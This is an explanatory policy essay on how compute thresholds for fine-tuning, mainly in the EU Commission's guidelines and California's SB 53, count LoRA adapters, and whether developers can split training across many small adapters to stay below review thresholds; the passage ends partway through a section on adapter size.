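# Fine-tuning oversight thresholds and the combination of many small adapters

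## Adapters, thresholds and the splitting problem

Governments have begun to regulate advanced AI models according to how much computation was used to train them. Developers of models above a set threshold may have to notify a regulator, test the model or report serious incidents, while those below it have lighter duties or none. Some rules and proposals set a similar threshold for changes to an existing model, so that only large changes are reviewed.

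A developer may be able to get around a fine-tuning threshold by training several adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that alter a model's behaviour, keeping each one under the limit, and then applying them all to the same model. Whether this works depends partly on what regulators count under the rules and partly on how well the adapters work together, since adapters do not always combine well.

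### Training and how to count it

A language model has a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Developers set most of them during pre-training, when the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) throughout an enormous body of text and an algorithm corrects the weights after each wrong prediction. Fine-tuning is further training of the pre-trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as medical records or examples of polite answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) classes fine-tuning among the "enhancements" that follow the main training run, which takes most of the computation.

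Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes, not the speed at which they are performed. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For example, one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

For most language models there is a shortcut, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) recommend to developers who need to know where they stand under the EU AI Act:

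C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is about how many operations training takes per weight for each token. The computer first multiplies by each weight and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per weight. Working backwards through the model to find how each weight contributed to the error takes about four more. The European Commission gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, for which 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² is about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Developers may instead multiply the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. The Commission accepts an error of 30% for either method.

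The same formula works for fine-tuning, where D is much smaller. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, applies it to Llama 3 405B, a large model from Meta. The study's estimate for supervised fine-tuning, which it calls an educated guess, is 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1% of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that went into pre-training. That share is typical of older models, but it can be higher. The study also cites an estimate of roughly 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developer invested heavily in teaching it to reason after pre-training.

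### What an adapter is

Ordinary fine-tuning may change every weight, and the result is then a second model as large as the first. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation, which has become the commonest kind of adapter. A model's weights sit in rectangular tables of numbers, or matrices. For each matrix W that the developer wants to change, LoRA substitutes

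W' = W + γBA

Training leaves the original matrix W unchanged and adjusts only two new matrices, B and A. The constant γ scales their effect. B is tall and thin and A is short and wide, but their product has the same shape as W, so the two can be added entry by entry. B starts at zero, so all of an adapter's effect comes from its own training.

B and A take up little storage because they are thin. Hu and colleagues tested the method on OpenAI's GPT-3, which has square matrices with 12,288 rows and columns, or about 151 million entries each. If B has four columns and A has four rows (a "rank" of 4), the two together have 98,304 entries. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of GPT-3's matrices at this rank, which cut the file that a developer must save for each fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions then need about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, compared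 with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

Since W never changes, people only need to store or send B and A. Anyone with the base model can download the adapter, which is a small file, and apply it to get the modified model. The adapter is of little use without its base model, because its numbers are corrections to those particular weights.

A low-rank correction seems to be enough for most fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models. LoRA did equally well on small and medium-sized datasets when applied to all the model's layers, but fell behind when the data exceeded what the adapter could hold. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from a score for each attempt, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning.

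LoRA saves far less computation than storage. Every training token still has to pass forwards and backwards through all the frozen weights, and LoRA omits only the step that would have updated them. Thinking Machines calculate that a training pass with LoRA takes slightly more than two thirds of the FLOP of full fine-tuning, so the 6 in the formula above becomes roughly a 4. Even an adapter ten thousand times smaller than its base model therefore takes roughly two thirds as much compute to train as a full fine-tune on the same data, so it could fall far below a limit on file size and still exceed a limit on compute.

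Developers can build a combined model from several adapters in two ways. Merging turns the adapters into one set of weights by arithmetic, in the simplest case by adding each adapter's γBA to W. Stacking keeps the adapter files separate and applies them together when the model runs. This differs from a common commercial arrangement in which one server holds many adapters in memory but applies only one to each customer's request, so the adapters never act together.

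### Why regulators use thresholds

The case for compute thresholds is mostly practical, and nobody who defends them seriously claims that FLOP measure danger. A developer can easily calculate training compute from figures it already has. It can estimate the total before training starts, and knows it before release, when a regulator can still ask for precautions. A cloud company can check the total without seeing the model or its data. Training with more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares small firms. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶.

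Compute is only loosely linked to risk, through several steps. More compute tends to mean better prediction of text, better prediction tends to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more potential for harm. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and want thresholds to serve only as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations of what those models can do should then decide which safeguards they need. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes the more general point that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold sets a single cutoff. Any threshold will therefore misclassify some cases near it.

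If a threshold is only a filter, falling below it does not show that an adapter is safe. Heim and Koessler also argue that compute thresholds are hard to circumvent, since a developer who trains with less compute generally gets a less capable model. This is persuasive for a single training run, but it does not cover a developer who splits the full amount of compute across several runs, because each run then uses less compute while the total stays the same.

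Heim and Koessler would not count fine-tuning towards the threshold. They argue that it usually uses little compute compared with pre-training, and that so many downstream developers do it so often that measuring each new version would be very burdensome. But they also cite estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements after pre-training can raise a model's capabilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They therefore propose setting the pre-training threshold with those gains in mind and having evaluators fine-tune the base model to see what it could become capable of. This is sensible for the kinds of fine-tuning that evaluators think to try, but less reassuring for a combination of adapters that nobody had trained at the time of the evaluation.

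Other rule-makers do count modifications. Under the Commission's guidelines, a downstream modifier (someone other than the original developer who changes a model) can become responsible for the model as a provider if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, one of which would prohibit post-training above 10²³ FLOP and separately cap training as a whole at 10²⁴ FLOP. Splitting most directly threatens limits like these, which apply to the modification.

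### Five adapters of 30 units

Suppose a rule requires review of any modification that uses more than 100 units of training compute. A developer trains five adapters for the same base model, using 30 units for each, so none of them requires review. The developer then merges all five. The combined model has had 150 units of additional training, which would have required review if done in a single run.

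An aggregation rule, which says what to add together before applying the threshold, would formally close this gap. With the adapters counted jointly, the total passes the limit at the fourth, when it reaches 120. But the sum measures only the compute used, not the resulting capability. Five adapters trained on nearly the same examples may do little more together than one does alone, and adapters that change the same weights in different directions can weaken each other's effects. Erben and colleagues warn that counting the full compute of every model that goes into a merge overstates the gain in capability. The sum can also understate the risk. Two adapters with a total of 60 units would stay below the limit and escape review even under the aggregation rule, though they might make a more worrying model than the five.

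Merging also complicates a limit on size. While the adapters are separate files, anyone can add up their sizes. Once the developer has merged them, each new matrix W' has exactly as many entries as the old W, however many adapters went into it, so the combined model is the same size as the base model.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) treats fine-tuning and the reuse of existing models as two ways to obtain a capable model without crossing a compute threshold, and suggests counting the compute that a developer saves by such methods. The paper mainly considers one developer and one resulting model. Adapters complicate this because the same 150 units can come together in three different situations.

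### Three ways to reach 150

The first is deliberate splitting by one actor. The developer wants the 150-unit modification from the start, knows that it would trigger a review, and divides the work to avoid one. Financial regulators call the equivalent practice structuring. The developer holds all the relevant records but has a reason not to show them. This is a problem for present regimes, which, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), rely on self-reported figures and have no independent technical means of checking whether someone has used fine-tuning to get around a threshold. No one knows how often developers split work on purpose. Erben and colleagues consider a related trick, in which a developer "hides" FLOP by building one model out of several existing ones under a rule that counts only the largest. They found no evidence that it would become common.

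One organisation can also pass the threshold without intending to. A hospital group might train an adapter for discharge letters in January, another for billing codes in March, and three more by the end of the year, each for its own reason and each at 30 units. In December an engineer finds that the model works better with all five loaded at once. LoRA encourages this way of working because each new adapter takes up almost no storage. The group has all the records a regulator could want, but it had no reason to add up the figures. A rule against intentional evasion would not cover this case, while a rule that adds up everything one organisation trains would cover it along with a great many harmless collections of adapters. The second rule would also place the burden on the fourth adapter, which takes the total over the threshold but need not differ in any important way from the first.

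In the remaining situation, five strangers each train and publish an adapter, and a sixth person downloads all five and combines them. None of the five can know what the adapters will be combined with. The sixth may not know how much compute went into each file, and has done no training, since simple merging is just addition. If the sixth person stacks the adapters instead, the combination exists only while the model is running. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys existing compute-threshold regimes and finds that none attaches any obligation to that stage. A rule based on what each person had trained would record 30 units for each of the five publishers and zero for the sixth person, who is the only one to have had the combined model.

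## Which fine-tunes the law singles out, and what it counts

Of the jurisdictions discussed here, only the EU now applies a compute threshold specifically to modifications. The threshold comes from the European Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025. The AI Act itself does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for the result, although one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) says that general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act, has had the power to impose fines since August 2026, and intends to follow its guidelines in its enforcement.

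The guidelines appear to have remained unchanged through 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from the end of July, describes an amending regulation, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", that became applicable that month. The amendments it lists mostly concern high-risk systems, deadlines and a new prohibition, and none concerns downstream modifiers. Mayer Brown gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines, probably by mistake, since the criterion it describes is the one from 2025. The European Commission's web page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, mentions no second version.

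### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the basic test in paragraph 62, a downstream modifier counts as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes how general the model is, what it can do or the systemic risk it poses. Systemic risk means the large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The Commission borrowed the idea from EU product law, under which a product may count as new after an overhaul meant to change its original performance, purpose or type.

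A significant change is hard to measure in advance, so paragraph 63 adds an "indicative criterion": the modification took more than a third as much training compute as the original model. The Commission chose a fraction because the same fine-tuning data costs more compute on a larger model. The formula C ≈ 6 × P × D shows what the fraction amounts to. If the modifier retrains all the weights, the number of parameters is the same above and below the line and cancels out:

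(6 × P × D_modification) / (6 × P × D_original) = D_modification / D_original

A modifier meets the criterion by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. With LoRA, the factor of 6 falls to roughly 4 for the modification only, so the threshold rises to about half as many tokens. Few people fine-tune at anything near that scale. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently qualify and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

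Lawyers can disagree about how much the one-third fraction matters. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, treats significant change as the core test and one third as a rule of thumb, which fits the wording of paragraphs 62 and 63. The European Commission's published answers to common questions apply the fraction more strictly, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. The difference matters when a company splits its fine-tuning across many adapters. If the fraction is the test, the company's status depends on how the adapters' compute is added up, but if significant change is the test, the Commission could pursue the company for adapters that together transform a model, regardless of that total.

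When a modifier does not know and cannot estimate how much compute the original model took, paragraph 64 sets the threshold at a third of a fixed number instead. For a base model with systemic risk, that number is 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the Act presumes such risk, so the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For any other general-purpose model, the number is 10²³ FLOP, the level at which the Commission generally considers a model that generates language to be general-purpose, so the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

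The modifier's duties depend heavily on whether the base model has systemic risk (paragraphs 68 to 71). Someone who becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model must document the modification, have a copyright policy for the data used in it and publish a summary of that data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. These duties cover only the modification, and a modifier who releases the result under a genuinely free and open-source licence is exempt from documenting it and appointing a representative. But if the base model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model has it too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A company modifying one of the largest models therefore has much more to gain by staying under the one-third threshold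 than a company modifying a smaller model, which would mostly avoid paperwork.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the one-third threshold covers only downstream actors, not the base model's original provider. Anything the original provider adds later, or has someone add on its behalf, counts as part of the same model (paragraph 23). The provider must track the model's total compute throughout its life and notify the Commission if the total will pass 10²⁵. Splitting a fine-tune into adapters therefore achieves little for the original provider, because the guidelines treat them as part of one model.

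Fine-tuning services make it harder to tell who has modified a model, because a customer may supply the data while the base model's developer runs the training and keeps the weights. A footnote in the guidelines leaves that question to be decided case by case and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor.

### Two meanings of training compute

Paragraph 63 uses the term "training compute", which the Commission defines in paragraph 118 of an annex (the cross-reference mistakenly gives 115). For a model without systemic risk, the term means the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For a model with systemic risk, or one being assessed for it, the term means the cumulative compute used to train the model.

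The cumulative figure is broader and includes, for example, the compute used to generate private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The figure leaves out evaluations, failed experiments whose results the developer discards, and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that some of the exclusions the Commission recommended that year could open loopholes.

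Under paragraph 121, when a developer creates a model by combining weights, "for example via model weight merging or model weight averaging", the compute used to train those weights counts toward the new model's cumulative total. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025), the draft that its AI Office released for comment in April, had a similar rule but gave other examples, such as assembling a model from several smaller expert networks. The final version is more explicit about merging and also covers the "hiding" of FLOP that Erben and colleagues considered.

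The 30% error margin comes from paragraph 123, under which the provider uses its best judgement but is expected to document its assumptions. In April the Commission had proposed accepting only approximations that changed the result by less than 5%.

### Five adapters on one base model

Suppose a base model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and another company trains five adapters for it at 6 × 10²³ FLOP each. These adapters are very large, each taking more compute than Erben and colleagues estimated for the whole supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B. One third of the base model's training compute is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

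| Adapters merged | Compute added (FLOP) | Share of the original | Base model plus adapters (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 10²³ | 10% | 6.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 30% | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 4 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 40% | 8.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 50% | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 7 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 70% | 1.02 × 10²⁵ |

If the adapters count together, the company passes the one-third criterion with the fourth adapter. With the seventh, the combined model also passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Act presumes systemic risk. If each adapter counts alone, the company never exceeds 10%.

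Paragraph 121 would add the adapters' compute together, but the Commission wrote it for a model's cumulative compute, while paragraph 63 concerns the compute used for a modification. There is a reasonable case for applying the rule to modifications too. Paragraph 63 uses the annex's definition of training compute, which generally counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Commission also based the criterion on its expectation that a model modified with this much compute will have changed significantly, and this reasoning applies to a merged model as well. It does not obviously depend on whether the compute went into one run or five, although it would be weaker if the adapters interfered with each other.

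The case against starts from the two definitions. The base model was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so unless the Commission has designated it as a systemic risk for other reasons, the narrower definition applies and only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" counts. A company could argue that training an adapter never updates the model's own parameters, and that the update happens only at the merge, a round of additions that takes almost no compute. But this reading would also exempt a single merged adapter that took as much compute to train as the base model, which the Commission can hardly have intended. The more natural view is that training the adapter produced the update that the merge applied.

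The case for adding up the adapters' compute would be stronger if the base model had systemic risk. If every figure in the example were ten times larger, the base model would have taken 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The cumulative definition, which includes the rule on merged weights, would then apply to it.

The words "the modification" are harder to interpret, because the Commission does not define when several changes make up one modification. A company that trains five adapters over a year and merges them in December might have made one modification of 50% or five of 10%. It is also unclear what the "original model" is if the company merges each adapter as soon as it is ready. The fifth adapter is 10% when measured against the base model but about 7% when measured against the model after four merges, a share that would shrink with each further adapter. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier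 Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that laws often fail in their purpose when they do not carefully define ambiguous technical terms, and "modification" is probably such a term.

If a company trains five adapters and releases the merged result, the Commission would probably treat it as one modification of 50%. That reading fits the significant-change test, which concerns how the model has changed, not how the company organised the work. But it is an inference from several paragraphs, and a company would have arguments against it.

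In the seven-adapter case, paragraph 121 clearly applies, because the combined model's cumulative compute passes 10²⁵. But the resulting duties fall on a provider. If the company has made seven modifications of 10% each, the one-third criterion does not make it a provider, and the base model's developer did not make the combined model. The combined model would then be presumed to have systemic risk, but nobody would be clearly obliged to notify the Commission.

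Under the April draft, someone who modified a model without systemic risk took on the systemic-risk duties if the original compute and the modification together exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and the modifier knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, the original figure. The final guidelines do not contain this combined-compute rule, and its absence matters even for a modification that isn't split up. For example, a modification of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a base model of 8 × 10²⁴ brings the total to 1.05 × 10²⁵, but it is only 31% of the original compute. The April draft would have covered it, while under the final version the Commission would have to argue that the change was significant despite using less than a third of the original compute.

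The ordinary threshold was also far lower in April, at about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for modifying a general-purpose model of any size. Each of the five adapters would have exceeded it by a factor of about 200. To stay below it, the company would have had to divide its 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP among at least a thousand adapters. Making the threshold relative to the base model exempted many harmless fine-tunes, but it also made splitting practical for people who modify large models.

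If the company in the same example did not know the base model's compute and could not estimate it, the substitute in paragraph 64 would lower its threshold from 2 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, a sixtieth of the original. The first adapter alone would then use 18 times the threshold. A company that knows the base model's compute can train three adapters without reaching its threshold, even if their compute is added together. This gives modifiers a reason to find out that number, which may be desirable, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on what base-model developers publish.

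The permitted error of 30% makes the outcome uncertain for cases near a threshold. Four adapters took 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but an estimate of 1.85 × 10²⁴ would be within the margin and below the one-third line. For five adapters, the lowest acceptable estimate is about 2.3 × 10²⁴, which is still above the line if the base model's figure is right. The seven-adapter total exceeds 10²⁵ by only 2%, so a small error in the base model's figure could determine whether it crosses that threshold. The margin is for honest uncertainty and does not allow a company to pick the lowest figure in the range, although it would be difficult to prove that a company had done so.

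### Stacked adapters and adapters from strangers

Stacking should make no difference to the analysis, because it makes no difference to the calculation. For an input x and two adapters, the stacked model computes

Wx + γ₁B₁A₁x + γ₂B₂A₂x = (W + γ₁B₁A₁ + γ₂B₂A₂)x

The right-hand side is what the model computes after someone merges the adapters by simple addition. Merged and stacked adapters produce identical outputs apart from rounding, so a rule that counted merged adapters but not stacked ones would depend on how the developer saved the files.

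The guidelines cover stacking less clearly than merging. Paragraph 121 applies where someone has created a model by combining weights or by "integrating pre-existing model weights", and its examples all produce one new set of weights, whereas a stack leaves the base model and the adapters as separate files. The Commission understands "model" broadly, partly because merging makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. Its general rule about counting everything that contributed to capabilities could also cover a stack. But its April draft excluded methods that improve a model only while it runs, such as scaffolding, the software built around a model. The final version omits that exclusion and adds nothing about stacking in its place.

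A provider's duties begin when it places a model on the EU market, so it also matters who supplies the combined model. A company that offers customers a stacked model over the internet clearly places it on the market. Internal use can count too if it is essential for providing a service to others or affects people's rights. A hospital group's use of five stacked adapters to write discharge letters might well count. Someone who publishes five separate adapters and leaves users to load them together has arguably never placed the combined model on the market.

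The guidelines cover adapters made by different people when a company or consortium organises the work. A company that has a model developed on its behalf is the provider, so it would still be the provider if it hired five contractors to train one adapter each. If several people or organisations develop a model for a consortium, the coordinator is usually the provider, although the Commission would look at each case.

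Paragraph 121 depends on which weights went into the model, not on who trained them, so a person who merges five strangers' adapters would have to include all five in the cumulative total. Paragraph 63 refers to the compute "used for the modification" without specifying by whom, and the Commission does not say whether other people's compute counts. If it counts, the modification totals 50% of the original model's training compute, and the person becomes a provider just by merging the adapters. If it does not count, that person has used almost no compute, each publisher has used 10%, and nobody is responsible for the combined model as a provider under the one-third criterion.

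The first reading would also be hard to comply with. Paragraph 64 provides substitutes for a modifier who does not know the base model's compute, but the guidelines provide none for an adapter whose compute is unknown. An adapter's dimensions show its rank but not the number of tokens it was trained on, which the formula requires. Anyone merging downloaded adapters would depend on their publishers having recorded that number.

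### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws set no separate threshold for downstream modifiers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), signed by Governor Gavin Newsom on 29 September 2025, applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the statutory definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the total must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes this as a cumulative count.

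For a developer that fine-tunes its own model, this wording is clearer than the EU guidelines. The word "any" covers every adapter, so nobody has to decide whether five adapters are one modification. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a base model and then trains five adapters at 3 × 10²⁴ each. Each adapter uses only about 3% of the base model's compute, but the fourth brings the total to 1.02 × 10²⁶ and makes the combined model a frontier model. Under the EU guidelines, a downstream company that trained the same five adapters would have used less than 17% of the original compute, well below the one-third threshold.

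California's count is much less useful when someone other than the model's original developer adds the adapters. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and who "has used, or intends to use" the required amount of computing power. A company that downloads another firm's model and adds five adapters has supplied only the compute for the adapters, so on that wording it is not a frontier developer. It could be argued that the original run counts as well, since the definition of a frontier model includes it, but the definition of the developer depends on what the person has used. People who publish adapters, or merge other people's, would normally fall outside the law for the same reason.

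SB 53 also sets a revenue threshold. According to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, large developers with more than $500 million in revenue must create detailed safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. The statute counts the revenue of a developer and its affiliates together, so a corporate group cannot avoid the heavier duties by dividing its income among subsidiaries. The compute definitions refer only to "the person" and "the developer". If one subsidiary trains the base model and another trains the adapters, the group must combine their revenue, but it is less clear whether it must also combine their compute.

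New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses a similar revenue test. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* groups the two laws because both protect whistleblowers and require transparency reports with risk assessments.

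Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor who examines the developer as a whole is more likely to notice a combination of adapters than a reviewer who receives one model at a time.

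How fine-tunes are counted matters less in New York and Illinois because their laws focus on large developers. A definition like California's would count the adapters that a developer applies to its own model but exclude those of other parties. However a state counted the compute, a small firm that combines adapters would escape duties reserved for large developers.

California nearly adopted its own fine-tuning threshold. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have covered a fine-tuned version of an already covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Four adapters of 10²⁵ FLOP each would have raised the same difficulty as in Europe. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, each would cost about $7 million and fall below both limits, but together they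 would take 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $28 million, exceeding both. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. He then convened a working group to draw up a policy framework for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 53, which followed, counts fine-tuning compute toward the model's total and sets no separate threshold for it.

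The revoked Executive Order 14110 applied its main reporting threshold to the training of a model and set no separate threshold for fine-tuning.

### One modification, a whole model or a developer

The rules differ most in what they measure, and splitting affects each kind differently.

| What the rule measures | Rule | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| One modification | EU guidelines, paragraph 63 | More than a third of the original training compute | In use, not binding |
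| One modification | SB 1047, fine-tuning clause | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $10 million | Vetoed in 2024 |
| A whole model | EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | In force |
| A whole model | SB 53, definition of a frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations | In force |
| A whole model | Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revoked |
| A developer | SB 53 and the RAISE Act, duties of large developers | More than $500 million in annual revenue | In force in California, from January 2027 in New York |

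Splitting a fine-tune into many adapters most weakens thresholds that apply to a single modification, because the developer largely decides where one modification ends and the next begins. A threshold for a whole model is harder to avoid because it counts the base model's compute plus that of every adapter, so splitting the work doesn't lower the total as long as someone keeps track of it. But someone must still be legally responsible for the combined model. The EU guidelines are unclear about who that is when a downstream company combines the adapters, and SB 53 generally counts only the compute a developer has used itself.

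A revenue threshold does not depend on compute, so a company with $500 million in revenue cannot change its status by training five adapters instead of one. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues generally for regulating large frontier AI developers rather than models or uses, noting that American law has regulated corporate entities for centuries, often successfully. But a revenue threshold excludes small firms by design, and merging adapters is cheap enough for a small firm, or one person with a computer, to do.

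## How far below the thresholds a single adapter falls

Regulators could measure an adapter by its training compute, its size or the amount of data it was trained on, and these measures can differ widely for the same adapter. The EU now applies only the compute measure to modifications. Training an ordinary adapter for a large model takes less than a millionth of the compute used to train the base model.

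### What freezing the weights saves

The 6 in C ≈ 6 × P × D covers three multiplications per weight, at about two FLOP each. One runs the model forwards, one carries the error back to earlier layers, and one computes how the weight should change. LoRA skips only the last, which saves about a third of the work. It still has to carry the error back through the frozen layers, because the error is needed to update the adapters in earlier layers.

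Erben and colleagues give a general formula for models with some frozen weights:

C ≈ (2 × trained parameters + 4 × total parameters) × tokens

Training every parameter takes the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Adding an adapter with a parameters to a base model with P parameters brings the total to P + a, and training only the adapter takes 4P + 6a FLOP per token.

An adapter's size hardly affects the compute needed to train it. On Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, a rank-1 adapter on all layers has about 3 million parameters and a rank-256 adapter has about 700 million. Training takes about 32 billion FLOP per token for the smaller adapter and 36 billion for the larger one. The larger adapter has more than 200 times as many parameters but takes only 13% more compute to train on the same data.

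### How many adapters reach one third

Suppose the base model saw D tokens in training and each adapter sees d. Ignoring the small 6a term, the arithmetic is:

One third of the original compute = (6 × P × D) / 3 = 2 × P × D

Compute for one adapter ≈ 4 × P × d

Number of adapters needed ≈ (2 × P × D) / (4 × P × d) = D / (2d)

The size of the base model cancels out, as it does for a full fine-tune. Both D and d count tokens processed, so three passes through the same dataset count three times. The result also assumes that the regulator adds the adapters together, which the EU guidelines leave uncertain.

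Training Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Training an adapter takes only about 4 FLOP per parameter per token, because the base model's weights are frozen and their gradients aren't computed. If each adapter were trained on 10 million tokens, roughly the text of 75 to 100 books, a developer would need about 780,000 adapters to reach one third of the original training compute.

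Some fine-tuning datasets are much larger than that. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, trained adapters for writing clinical notes, using up to 30,000 examples of about 6,000 tokens each, or about 180 million tokens in all. Under the assumptions behind Erben and colleagues' estimate, Meta's supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B used about 144 billion tokens. The table shows how much compute it would take to train adapters for that model on these amounts of data.

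| Data for each adapter | Tokens | FLOP per adapter | Adapters needed to reach one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modest fine-tuning dataset | 10 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 780,000 |
| Baseten's largest clinical dataset | 180 million | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 43,000 |
| Meta's supervised fine-tuning (estimate) | 144 billion | 2.3 × 10²³ | 54 |
| Half as many tokens as in pre-training | 7.8 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1 |

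Developers don't need to split an ordinary fine-tune to stay under the EU threshold. Dividing 10 million tokens among five adapters would gain them nothing, because a single adapter is already 780,000 times below the threshold.

The number of adapters needed to reach the European Commission's relative threshold depends only on how many tokens the base model was trained on, not on its size. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists these token counts for several open models. Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters were both trained on 36 trillion tokens, so either would need 1.8 million adapters trained on 10 million tokens each. Tri-7B, from the company Trillion Labs, was trained on 2 trillion and would need 100,000. The threshold therefore allows more fine-tuning of a model that was trained for longer.

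The fixed thresholds for modifiers who cannot find out or estimate the original compute are lower, but a single adapter still falls far below them. On Llama 3 405B, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to train about 206,000 adapters on 10 million tokens each. On an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters, 3.3 × 10²² FLOP is enough to train about 104,000.

### Where splitting could matter

Some modifications use more than a third of the original model's compute, which is the EU threshold. In March 2026 the coding tool company Cursor confirmed that it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor executive's estimate that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base model. If so, Cursor's own training took about three times as much compute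 as the original, or about nine times the threshold. Moonshot's statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), describes this training as continued pre-training and "high-compute RL training" (reinforcement learning). A company planning work on that scale would have to split it into at least nine parts to keep each one from exceeding the threshold.

Splitting is also more practical under lower thresholds. One of the proposed international agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU* would prohibit post-training above 10²³ FLOP. An adapter for Llama 3 405B trained on as much data as Meta's supervised fine-tuning would take 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP and exceed that limit, but three adapters trained on a third of the data each would take about 7.8 × 10²² FLOP apiece and comply. The Commission's draft of April 2025 had a threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. A company with 5 billion tokens of data for the same model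 would have exceeded it with one adapter, which would have taken 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, but could have stayed below it by splitting the data among three, which would have taken 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP each.

### Measuring the adapter's size

Neither the EU guidelines nor California's SB 53 uses an adapter's parameter count or file size, and no other rule in force appears to. A size limit is therefore hypothetical, but it is attractive because anyone with the file can measure it without relying on the developer's training records.

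For a matrix with d_in columns and d_out rows, a LoRA adapter of rank r has

r × (d_in + d_out) parameters

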